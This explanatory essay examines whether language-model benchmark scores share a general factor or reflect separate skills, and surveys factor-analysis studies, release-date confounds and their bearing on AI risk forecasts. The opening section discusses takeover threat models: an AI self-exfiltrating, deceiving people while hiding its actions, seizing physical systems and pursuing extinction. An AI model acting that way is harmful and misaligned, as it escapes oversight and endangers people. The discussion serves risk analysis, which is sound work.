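# How jagged AI capability profiles are: a general factor versus independent skills

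## The question, and how a general factor is computed from test scores

Researchers measure what a large language model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's capability profile is its levels on a set of skills, measured on a common scale. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which suggests a single underlying ability. Yet a model may solve difficult mathematics problems and fail at something that most people find easy. How far each observation holds matters for forecasts of AI progress, and in particular for one argument about catastrophic risk.

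The gating argument is that a catastrophe needing several capabilities cannot happen until AI has all of them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, gives a version of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues looked for ways an AI system could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and they identified four requirements. The system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. They concluded that the attempt would fail if the system lacked any one of these. The first requirement is a goal, but the other three are abilities that a system may have to a greater or lesser degree.

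Suppose a route to catastrophe needs five skills: self-exfiltration (a system copying itself out of its developer's computers), AI research, persuasion, virus design, and maintaining power and machinery without human help. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that AI systems first reach the necessary thresholds in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2033. The last skill then arrives four years after the average date of 2029. According to the gating argument, the route stays closed for those four years, even though AI systems have passed four of the five thresholds by 2029. If all five skills arrived between 2028 and 2030, the delay would be about one year and the argument would be much less reassuring.

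The first four skills in this example come from *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a less reassuring post on the forum LessWrong. It describes the four as strongly correlated with a system's overall intelligence, and therefore likely to arrive close together. It also questions the value of a long delay, since the other dangerous skills would keep improving until the "last puzzle piece" was in place. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly suggests that AI systems may now lack one factor, such as long-term memory, and may advance abruptly once a developer supplies it. All of these writers accept that several things must come together, but they differ on how long the last one is likely to take and whether the wait is useful.

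### Three separate questions

Discussions of this subject often run three questions together.

One question about jaggedness is whether models that are good at one skill are also good at others. Researchers answer it by scoring many models on two skills and computing the correlation, *r*, between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when models that do well on one skill tend to do badly on the other. This compares models with each other, not with humans.

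A different question is how uneven a single model's abilities are compared with people's. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, a term that Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. One of her examples is an AI system that ran a small shop at Anthropic, an AI company. It sometimes made up the address for customers' payments, so the money could not reach it, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Few people who could manage the rest of the job would make those mistakes.

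The gating argument depends on how far apart the dates are when AI systems first reach each required threshold. A skill's arrival time is the date when some AI system first reaches the threshold for that skill, so it depends on the best system at each date rather than on the whole collection of models, as a score correlation does.

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that five successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 on a test of reading clock faces, where most people score above 90. The score correlation is exactly 1, yet each model is very uneven by human standards. The fifth model scores 90 in mathematics, but at the same pace developers would need another 13 models to reach 90 on clocks. Conversely, if one company built models only for mathematics and a rival only for clocks, the score correlation across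 their models would be negative, yet both companies might cross their thresholds in the same month.

### Spearman's finding in people

Psychologists developed methods for measuring how abilities correlate long before language models existed. The starting point is *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), which compared children's intelligence with their ability to tell apart musical pitches, weights and shades of light. At a village school with 24 children, Spearman correlated three sensory tests with three people's ratings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25. At a second school, pupils' results in Classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.71.

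When all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, later known as *g*, that every test draws on to some extent. Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that he regarded *g* as more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy".

Spearman's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. After he corrected for measurement error, the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination was 1.01 at one school and 1.04 at the other, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He was more careful about irrelevant influences. In another small group, the raw correlation between discrimination and intelligence was −0.25, but it became +0.41 after he corrected for measurement error and removed the effect of age. Studies of language models need to take a similar precaution with release dates.

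Later work has greatly strengthened the evidence for the positive manifold in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the psychological literature and reports that researchers have replicated the finding across many test batteries and populations, with a single component typically accounting for 40–60% of the variance. It also reports that *g* factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another. How to interpret the 40–60% figure depends on how researchers compute it.

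### From a table of scores to a share of variance

The computation starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the cells contained a score, because developers seldom run new models on old tests or old models on new ones. A researcher has to drop the incomplete rows or fill the gaps. Krakauer's main analysis uses five benchmarks and keeps the 19 models that have scores on all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead fills each gap with an estimate from the five nearest neighbours in the data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

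The researcher then standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model, whatever the benchmark. In the invented example, the mathematics and clock columns both become −1.26, −0.63, 0, 0.63 and 1.26, so the 65-point gap between the fifth model's two scores disappears. For the same reason, a factor computed from standardised scores cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share.

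The researcher uses the standardised columns to compute the correlation between scores on each pair of benchmarks, then arranges the results in a square table called the correlation matrix. Each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal is all ones. A positive manifold requires every other entry to be above zero. Krakauer accepts an entry only if at least five models have scores on both benchmarks.

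The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the largest variance across models, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Its weights form the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the corresponding eigenvalue, λ₁. The second component has the largest variance among weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, under the same constraint on the weights, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. A model's score on the first component is its estimated position on the general factor.

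A benchmark's weight in a component is its loading. If the loadings on the first component are all positive and of similar size, the component is close to a plain average of the tests. In Krakauer's set of five benchmarks, the loadings lie between 0.44 and 0.46, and equal weights would be 0.447. Some researchers multiply these weights by the square root of λ₁, which turns each loading into the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Loadings from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

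Every standardised column has a variance of 1, so a table with *K* benchmarks has a total variance of *K*, and the first component's share is λ₁/*K*. For Krakauer's five benchmarks, λ₁ = 4.50, so the share is 4.50/5, or 90%. This means that one dimension accounts for 90% of the differences between models in their standardised scores. It does not measure how high the scores are or how they compare with a person's.

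### Why the number of benchmarks matters

A simple case shows how a share of variance relates to the underlying correlations. Suppose that *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same positive value *r*. Each row of the correlation matrix then contains a single 1 and *K*−1 entries equal to *r*. Equal weights on all benchmarks give the first component, and its eigenvalue is the sum of a row, 1 + (*K*−1)*r*. The remaining *K*−1 eigenvalues all equal 1−*r*. The share of the first component is therefore

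share = (1 + (*K*−1)*r*) / *K* = *r* + (1−*r*)/*K*.

The second form separates the correlation from a surplus that shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. With *r* = 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance of 4 benchmarks but only 51% of the variance of 40, although the benchmarks are equally correlated in both cases. With no correlation, the first of 4 components still accounts for 25%.

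| Correlation between every pair of tests | Share, 4 tests | Share, 15 tests | Share, 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.30 | 47.5% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.73 | 79.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.90 | 92.5% | 90.7% | 90.3% |

Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula still works well when they are similar. Krakauer groups the models by period and analyses four benchmarks in each. In one period the average correlation was 0.90, for which the formula gives 92.5%, and he found 92%. In the next it was 0.73, for which the formula gives 79.8%, and he found 80%. The formula is less accurate for the latest period, where the average was 0.43. It gives 57%, but he found 64%. When correlations are unequal, the formula gives a lower limit on the first component's share, because that component always captures at least as much variance as equal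 weights would.

The same formula converts between published average correlations and first-component shares. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports an average correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks, which implies that the first component accounts for about 75% of the variance. Epoch AI used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores, so the 75% strictly applies to ranks. It also warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks whose models span many years, since an early model and a recent one rank the same way on almost any test. For people, a share of 40–60% on a battery of ten tests corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.33 to 0.56.

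### Factor analysis and the number of factors

Principal component analysis works on all the variance in the table, including errors and peculiarities that belong to a single benchmark. Factor analysis separates the two. It treats each score as the sum of a part that comes from common factors and a part specific to the test. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied the method to 60 models and 44 tasks. In their notation the correlation matrix is

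**R** = **ΛΛ**ᵀ + **Ψ**,

where **Λ** contains the loadings of the tests on the factors and **Ψ** is a diagonal matrix. The squared loadings of a test add up to its communality, the portion of its variance that the common factors explain. The rest is its uniqueness, and this is what **Ψ** contains. The fitting procedure looks for the loadings and uniquenesses that reproduce the observed correlations most closely.

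When every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, a single factor on which each test has a loading of √*r* reproduces all the correlations exactly, because √*r* × √*r* = *r*. Each test then has a communality of *r*, so the factor's share of the total variance is also *r*, whatever the number of tests. At *r* = 0.5, factor analysis gives 50% for both 4 and 40 tests, while principal component analysis gives 62.5% for 4 tests and 51% for 40. The principal component's share is higher because it includes some test-specific variance. With few benchmarks, the choice of method can therefore change the reported share by more than ten percentage points.

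When factor analysis produces two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, and researchers choose among them using a mathematical operation called rotation. Common rotations favour solutions in which each test loads heavily on a few factors and hardly at all on the others. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also spreads the variance of a large general factor over several narrower ones. Maimon and colleagues describe eight skills in their data, but such a result is not by itself evidence against a general factor. One would also have to look at the factors before rotation.

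Researchers must also decide how many factors are real. An old rule from the psychologist Henry Kaiser keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single test does. This rule keeps too many components in small samples, because random numbers produce some sizeable correlations by chance. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise is near (1 + √(*K*/*N*))² for *K* tests and *N* models, a standard result on random matrices. For 44 tests and 60 models this is about 3.4, far above Kaiser's limit of 1.

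Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those that arise by chance. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, often by shuffling each column separately to remove any true relation between benchmarks, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The researcher then keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than the random tables would normally produce. When Epoch AI ran this test on the scores behind its capabilities index, one component was far above the random level, a second was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

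Very small samples are a problem under any rule. Krakauer's latest period contains only four models, so although its second eigenvalue exceeds Kaiser's limit, he treats the apparent second factor as tentative until there is more data.

### A factor need not be a cause

None of these calculations can identify what produces the correlations. Spearman gave two examples. Two people's fortunes may rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock, while the weather may correlate with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. Something in common can be measured in both cases, but it is a single shared thing only in the first.

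Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first principal component of a set of tests, from psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all of them. A psychologist can accept psychometric *g* and still reject psychological *g*. One rival theory, for example, is that scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

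The distinction is at least as important for language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor in such data is often a proxy for model size. Developers may also improve many separate skills at once because their customers want all of them. A large first component could result from either of these, or from a single ability behind every score. The gating argument depends on which explanation is right. If one ability drives the five skills in the example, progress on four of them is good evidence about the fifth, but if developers pay for each skill separately, the correlation lasts only as long as they keep paying.

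### A single scale for models and benchmarks

Principal component analysis needs a fairly complete table of scores, and benchmark data are far from complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the possible cells. They therefore used a method related to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It rates models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as chess puzzles are rated on the same scale as the players who attempt them.

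Their model gives each AI model *m* one capability, *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, α_b. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

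The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current fit is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each model. The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an ECI score. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and it leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

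Unlike a principal component, the ECI assumes a single dimension from the start. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose this form for its simplicity. They can check the assumption afterwards by comparing predicted with actual scores. Their predictions are good for most benchmarks with enough data, but Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on one coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Humans are also hard to place on the same scale as models, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ordering by difficulty suits both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, addresses this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

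The formula can also be solved for the required level, which is the amount of general capability at which a skill crosses a given threshold score. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a threshold of 80%, the required level is *D*_b + ln(4)/α_b, or about 152 for ARC-AGI and 163 for WeirdML. These levels are almost 11 points apart, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, even though a single number for general capability determines a model's predicted scores on both benchmarks.

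## What factor studies of language models have found

Since 2023, researchers have applied factor analysis or principal component analysis to at least nine collections of language-model scores. Some report a single factor explaining as much as 90% of the variance, while others report three or eight distinct skills. The results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers chose different tests and models and extracted factors in different ways.

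### Early studies of public leaderboards

In one of the earliest and largest studies, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) collected scores for 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Of the leaderboard's 60 subtests, 57 were subjects from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Among the subtests Ilić kept, the average correlation was 0.84. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance, and adding a second raised the total only to 87%. Parallel analysis supported keeping two factors, but they correlated at 0.8 and the second had no clear meaning, so Ilić kept one.

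He then checked whether the factor depended on the choice of subtests. He drew two separate sets of ten at random, extracted a factor from each and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. This is high, but nearly all the subtests came from the same exam and had the same format. He also found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance among 88 models on GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests.

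Ilić had kept only the 22 subtests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, where guessing gives 25%. This was reasonable, because scores from guessing are mostly noise, but it means that the 85% describes skills that most models already had to some degree. The gating argument is mainly about skills that nearly every system still lacks, and a test on which all the models are guessing provides almost no information about how such a skill relates to the others.

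Many models on a public leaderboard are slight variations on one another, so 1,232 models provide fewer than 1,232 independent observations. To correct for this, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Less strict filters left 1,599 or 2,415 models and gave very similar results, so near-duplicates probably don't explain the general factor.

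All 12 tests in the study correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The expected model, taken from research on human intelligence, had four groups of abilities: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics. It did not give an interpretable solution. The final model has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a second, weaker factor that only the knowledge and reading tests share. The general factor accounts for 66% of the variance.

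Part of the gap between 66% and Ilić's earlier 85% comes from the method. With an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests, the first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance. The 66% figure is lower because the factor model assigns some of what the knowledge and reading tests share to the second factor.

Even so, the correlations are stronger than those in people, which average 0.45 to 0.50 according to figures Ilić and Gignac cite. One reason they give is that models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so their scores contain less measurement error. The average fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests, still above the human figure. They also accept that their tests were narrow, which may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 used MMLU questions, and none measured spatial ability.

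The lowest correlation in their data, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same MMLU subject, elementary mathematics. The average model scored 33% on one set and 31% on the other, not far above guessing. Two tests of closely related skills can therefore correlate weakly when both are too hard for most of the models.

Two other early studies found more than one dimension. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The language-modelling factor came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which is a different kind of measurement from an exam score. Factor analysis normally needs a sample larger than 29, so they checked the result by repeating the analysis with a Bayesian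 method.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) used principal component analysis to find a compact measure of capability. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in benchmark scores. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The same analysis can therefore show both a general factor and some narrower skills.

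### Studies with newer benchmarks

The best models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests in these early studies, so researchers have moved to harder ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks cover science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

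The loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Squared, these loadings mean that the factor accounts for 59% of the differences between models on the first and 89% on the second. This is probably the best current estimate for standard benchmarks, since the sample is fairly large, the tests are varied and factor analysis excludes variance specific to a single test. But Haznitrama and colleagues included only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models. These are popular benchmarks that developers are likely to pay attention to.

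Krakauer's figure of 90% comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and his wider data are less uniform. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. But in a set that included newer tests, the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. That correlation may be based on as few as five models, so the low value could easily be due to chance. He also finds a weaker general factor among the most recent models.

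Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* separates what all benchmarks have in common from what only similar ones share. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Its method note gives these two figures in the opposite order and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17, but the main text describes the correlations within categories as the higher ones.)

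These two medians give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in scores is due to general capability. Assume that each score is the sum of a general factor, a factor for the benchmark's category and a part unique to the benchmark. Assume also that these parts are uncorrelated and that each accounts for the same share of the variance in every benchmark. Two benchmarks from different categories then share only the general factor, so their median correlation of 0.68 implies that it accounts for 68% of the variance. Benchmarks from the same category also share the category factor, which accounts for a further 11% (0.79 − 0.68). The remaining 21% is unique to each benchmark. On these assumptions, the general factor explains about six times as much variance as the category factor.

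Epoch AI's component analysis of the scores behind the ECI found a much lower figure, with the first component accounting for about half the variance. The average correlation in these data must therefore be below about 0.5, compared with 0.73 in the other analysis. One difference is that Epoch AI's analysis includes more unusual tasks, such as controlling a desktop computer, understanding video and building factories in the game Factorio. Twelve benchmarks supply 80% of the weight in the first component, and none of them tests these three kinds of task.

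Several of the unusual tasks have large weights in the borderline second component. Agent tasks have positive weights, while video, a visual puzzle test and very advanced mathematics have negative ones. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on this component, perhaps because the company focuses on coding agents.

Maimon and colleagues divide model ability most finely, into eight skills that include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. In 25 of their 44 tasks, the model chooses an answer, and in the other 19 it writes one, which another model marks. They chose the number of factors partly so that the factors would together account for 85% of the variance, a share that Ilić reached with one factor.

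The eight factors are stable when the data change a little. Removing 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. But this stability does not show that all eight are substantial. The strongest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so that factor accounts for less than 15% of the variance of any task.

Some of the factors may also reflect answer format. Maimon and colleagues report that multiple-choice tasks and tasks that require writing mostly load on different factors. They included models if at least half of their outputs on the trial questions were valid, so a model's ability to answer in the required format could affect many of its scores at once.

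| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, with a Bayesian check | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with one general and one narrower factor | General factor, 66% |
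| Ruan and colleagues | Various model families | Standard benchmarks, including mathematics and coding | Principal components | Three components, about 97% together |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis with rotation | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI, components | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components, with gaps filled | First component about 50%, second borderline |
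| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 in common for each pair | 15 or 17 | Rank correlations | Median 0.73 (0.79 within categories, 0.68 across) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |

### Why the answers run from one factor to eight

Rotation explains much of the difference between finding one factor and finding several. Suppose half the tests in a set measure coding and half measure mathematics, with correlations of 0.79 within each half and 0.68 between the halves, matching Epoch AI's medians. Before rotation, factor analysis gives a general factor that accounts for 73.5% of the variance and a second factor, contrasting coding with mathematics, that accounts for 5.5%.

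Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a common rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. In the example, it produces two factors that each account for 39.5% of the variance. A coding test loads 0.77 on the first and 0.44 on the second, and a mathematics test does the reverse. The rotated and unrotated solutions both reproduce the correlations exactly and account for 79% of the variance in total. Yet a researcher who saw only the rotated version might conclude that coding and mathematics are largely separate skills. Ilić avoided varimax for this reason, noting that such rotations mathematically rule out a general factor.

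Other rotations allow the factors to correlate. In the example, the coding and mathematics factors would then correlate at 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. Similarly, in the real data, Ilić's two factors correlated at 0.80 on one leaderboard and 0.85 on the other, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.78 between theirs. Finding two or three factors is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, which appears as the correlation between them.

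The breadth of the tests also matters. Ilić's 85% comes mostly from subjects in one exam, and Krakauer's 90% comes from five popular benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% with a more varied set, and Epoch AI found about 50% when it included video, games and computer control. The comparison is imperfect because the models and methods also changed, but the lower figures are what one would expect if narrow sets of tests exaggerate the general factor. Using principal components instead of factor analysis makes too little difference to explain the pattern. Krakauer's 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 among the five benchmarks, so factor analysis would still have given a figure close to 88%.

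A wide range of model sizes also strengthens the general factor, because the smallest models do badly on everything. Maimon and colleagues used a narrower range, with open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When models differ less in overall ability, differences in training are easier to see.

Findings may also depend on the generation of models studied. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 older models, then used those factors to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones, with three to four times as much error as for the older models. They interpret the larger error as movement within the same set of skills, but it also means the factors describe newer models less well.

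The effect of missing scores is harder to assess. Only 0.02% of Ilić's scores were missing. Krakauer used only complete rows, which favours models and tests that developers commonly report together. Epoch AI filled gaps with estimates from similar models, which could bias the result either way. If the similar models have the same overall ability, the estimates will hide a model's particular strengths and weaknesses and make the general factor look stronger. If they are poor matches, the estimates will add noise and make it look weaker. Testing every model on every benchmark would remove this uncertainty, but it would be expensive, and some older models are no longer available.

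### Tests unlike the standard benchmarks

Developers know about nearly all the benchmarks in these studies and can train their models for them, so the general factor might not extend beyond these benchmarks. Epoch AI proposes checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual, and has not leaked into training data, correlates with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, which would distort the choice of tests.

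Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a check by adapting three psychological tests. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. In the Spatial Working Memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that it can rule out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it must work out a hidden rule for matching cards and then notice when the rule changes. Each test has text and image versions. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the tests to ten models and compared the results with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks.

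Models with higher averages on standard benchmarks also tended to have higher combined scores on this unusual set of three tests (correlation 0.86). With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.97, so the relation is almost certainly positive but its strength is uncertain.

However, a combined score can hide large exceptions, because averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each test. If ten tests each correlate at only 0.4 with the general factor and have nothing else in common, their average still correlates with the factor at about 0.81. A high correlation for the whole set is therefore weak evidence about any one skill in it, and the gating argument depends on individual skills.

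The image version of Raven's matrices appears to be an exception of this kind. Its correlation with the benchmark average was 0.09, so overall strength on standard benchmarks was a poor guide to which model would do best. Averaged over the seven types of pattern, the published results were 49% for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

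This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the general factor may not extend to every skill, but it is weak. If the calculation included all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Three of the ten scored 10% to 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the test could not distinguish between them. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in two models for this test because those models had used up their output limits. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

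The same image test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, which suggests that the two share a narrower skill. But only six models had scores on both, and the result depends heavily on one of them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and none of the other five reached 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation falls to about 0.65.

Haznitrama and colleagues found less support for narrower skills in the other two tests. They paired each test with a task meant to draw on the same ability. The correlation was 0.43 between a text version of the memory test and a task that requires a model to keep track of a long document, and 0.24 between the card-sorting test and a benchmark of switching between tasks. With only ten models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

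## How much of the correlation comes from release date, model size and choice of tests

A typical language model from 2025 beats a typical model from 2022 at mathematics, coding and science questions. Any sample that includes models from both years will show positive correlations among these tests, even if the skills are unrelated among models of the same age. Model size has a similar effect, because large models usually do better than small ones on most tests. Spearman had to remove the effect of age from his data on children for the same reason.

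### How a shared trend produces correlation

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts: the average score for models released at that time, and the model's own deviation from that average. The average rises in the same way on both tests, and the deviations are unrelated. The tests then vary together only because of the trend, so

*r* = trend variance / (trend variance + within-date variance).

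If the trend has a standard deviation of 20 points and deviations from it have a standard deviation of 8, *r* is 400/(400 + 64), or 0.86. Knowing that a model is good at one test for its age would still tell you nothing about whether it is good at the other for its age, so a correlation this high could be mistaken for strong evidence of a general ability.

In real data the deviations may correlate as well. Let *s* be the share of each test's variance that comes from the trend, and *w* the correlation between the deviations. Then

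*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*w*.

The value of *s* depends on how many years the sample covers. If scores rise steadily and developers release models at regular intervals, halving the period halves the trend's standard deviation. The table shows the effect when the deviations have a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Period covered | Standard deviation of trend | *r* if deviations are unrelated | *r* if deviations correlate at 0.5 |
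|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 points | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 10 points | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 5 points | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Real benchmarks differ at least as much in the periods they cover. Epoch AI contrasts results from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of task that models can complete, with Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. In a shorter version of its analysis, Epoch AI says that METR's measure and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, correlate highly with other benchmarks partly because they cover long periods, even though current models differ on them.

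The trend is also much stronger on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how consistently newer models beat older ones when each could use the largest amount of computation in the study. Its measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if newer models always do better and 0 if they do better as often as they do worse. It was 0.94 for hacking challenges, 0.87 for FrontierMath, 0.41 for SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and 0.07 for HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. Release date can therefore explain very little of any correlation between HealthBench and the other tests.

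### What remains after removing release date

Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping each model's deviation from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance on his five main benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, with a minimum of 0.47.

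Krakauer compares this 0.71 with a raw average of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. On the same five benchmarks, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies a raw average of about 0.88. The formula above gives about the same figure if the trend's share is 60%, roughly the middle of his range (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.88). On this estimate, the trend supplies about two-thirds of the raw correlation. Removing it lowers the correlation only from 0.88 to 0.71 because much of the variance is removed too, and the remaining deviations are closely correlated.

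A straight line may not remove the whole trend. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the deviations from the line could still include some shared movement over time. The 0.71 may therefore be somewhat too high as a measure of what models of the same age have in common.

Krakauer also limits the effect of release date by comparing periods. The first component's share fell from 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% for seven from April to September 2024, and to 64% for the four released after that. He interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

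The evidence for a decline is weak. The first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so the trend had more effect in the first and may explain part of the fall between them. He argues that it cannot, because the models in each period were only months apart. The last figure is even less informative because, with only four models, four unrelated tests would produce a first component of around 60% by chance.

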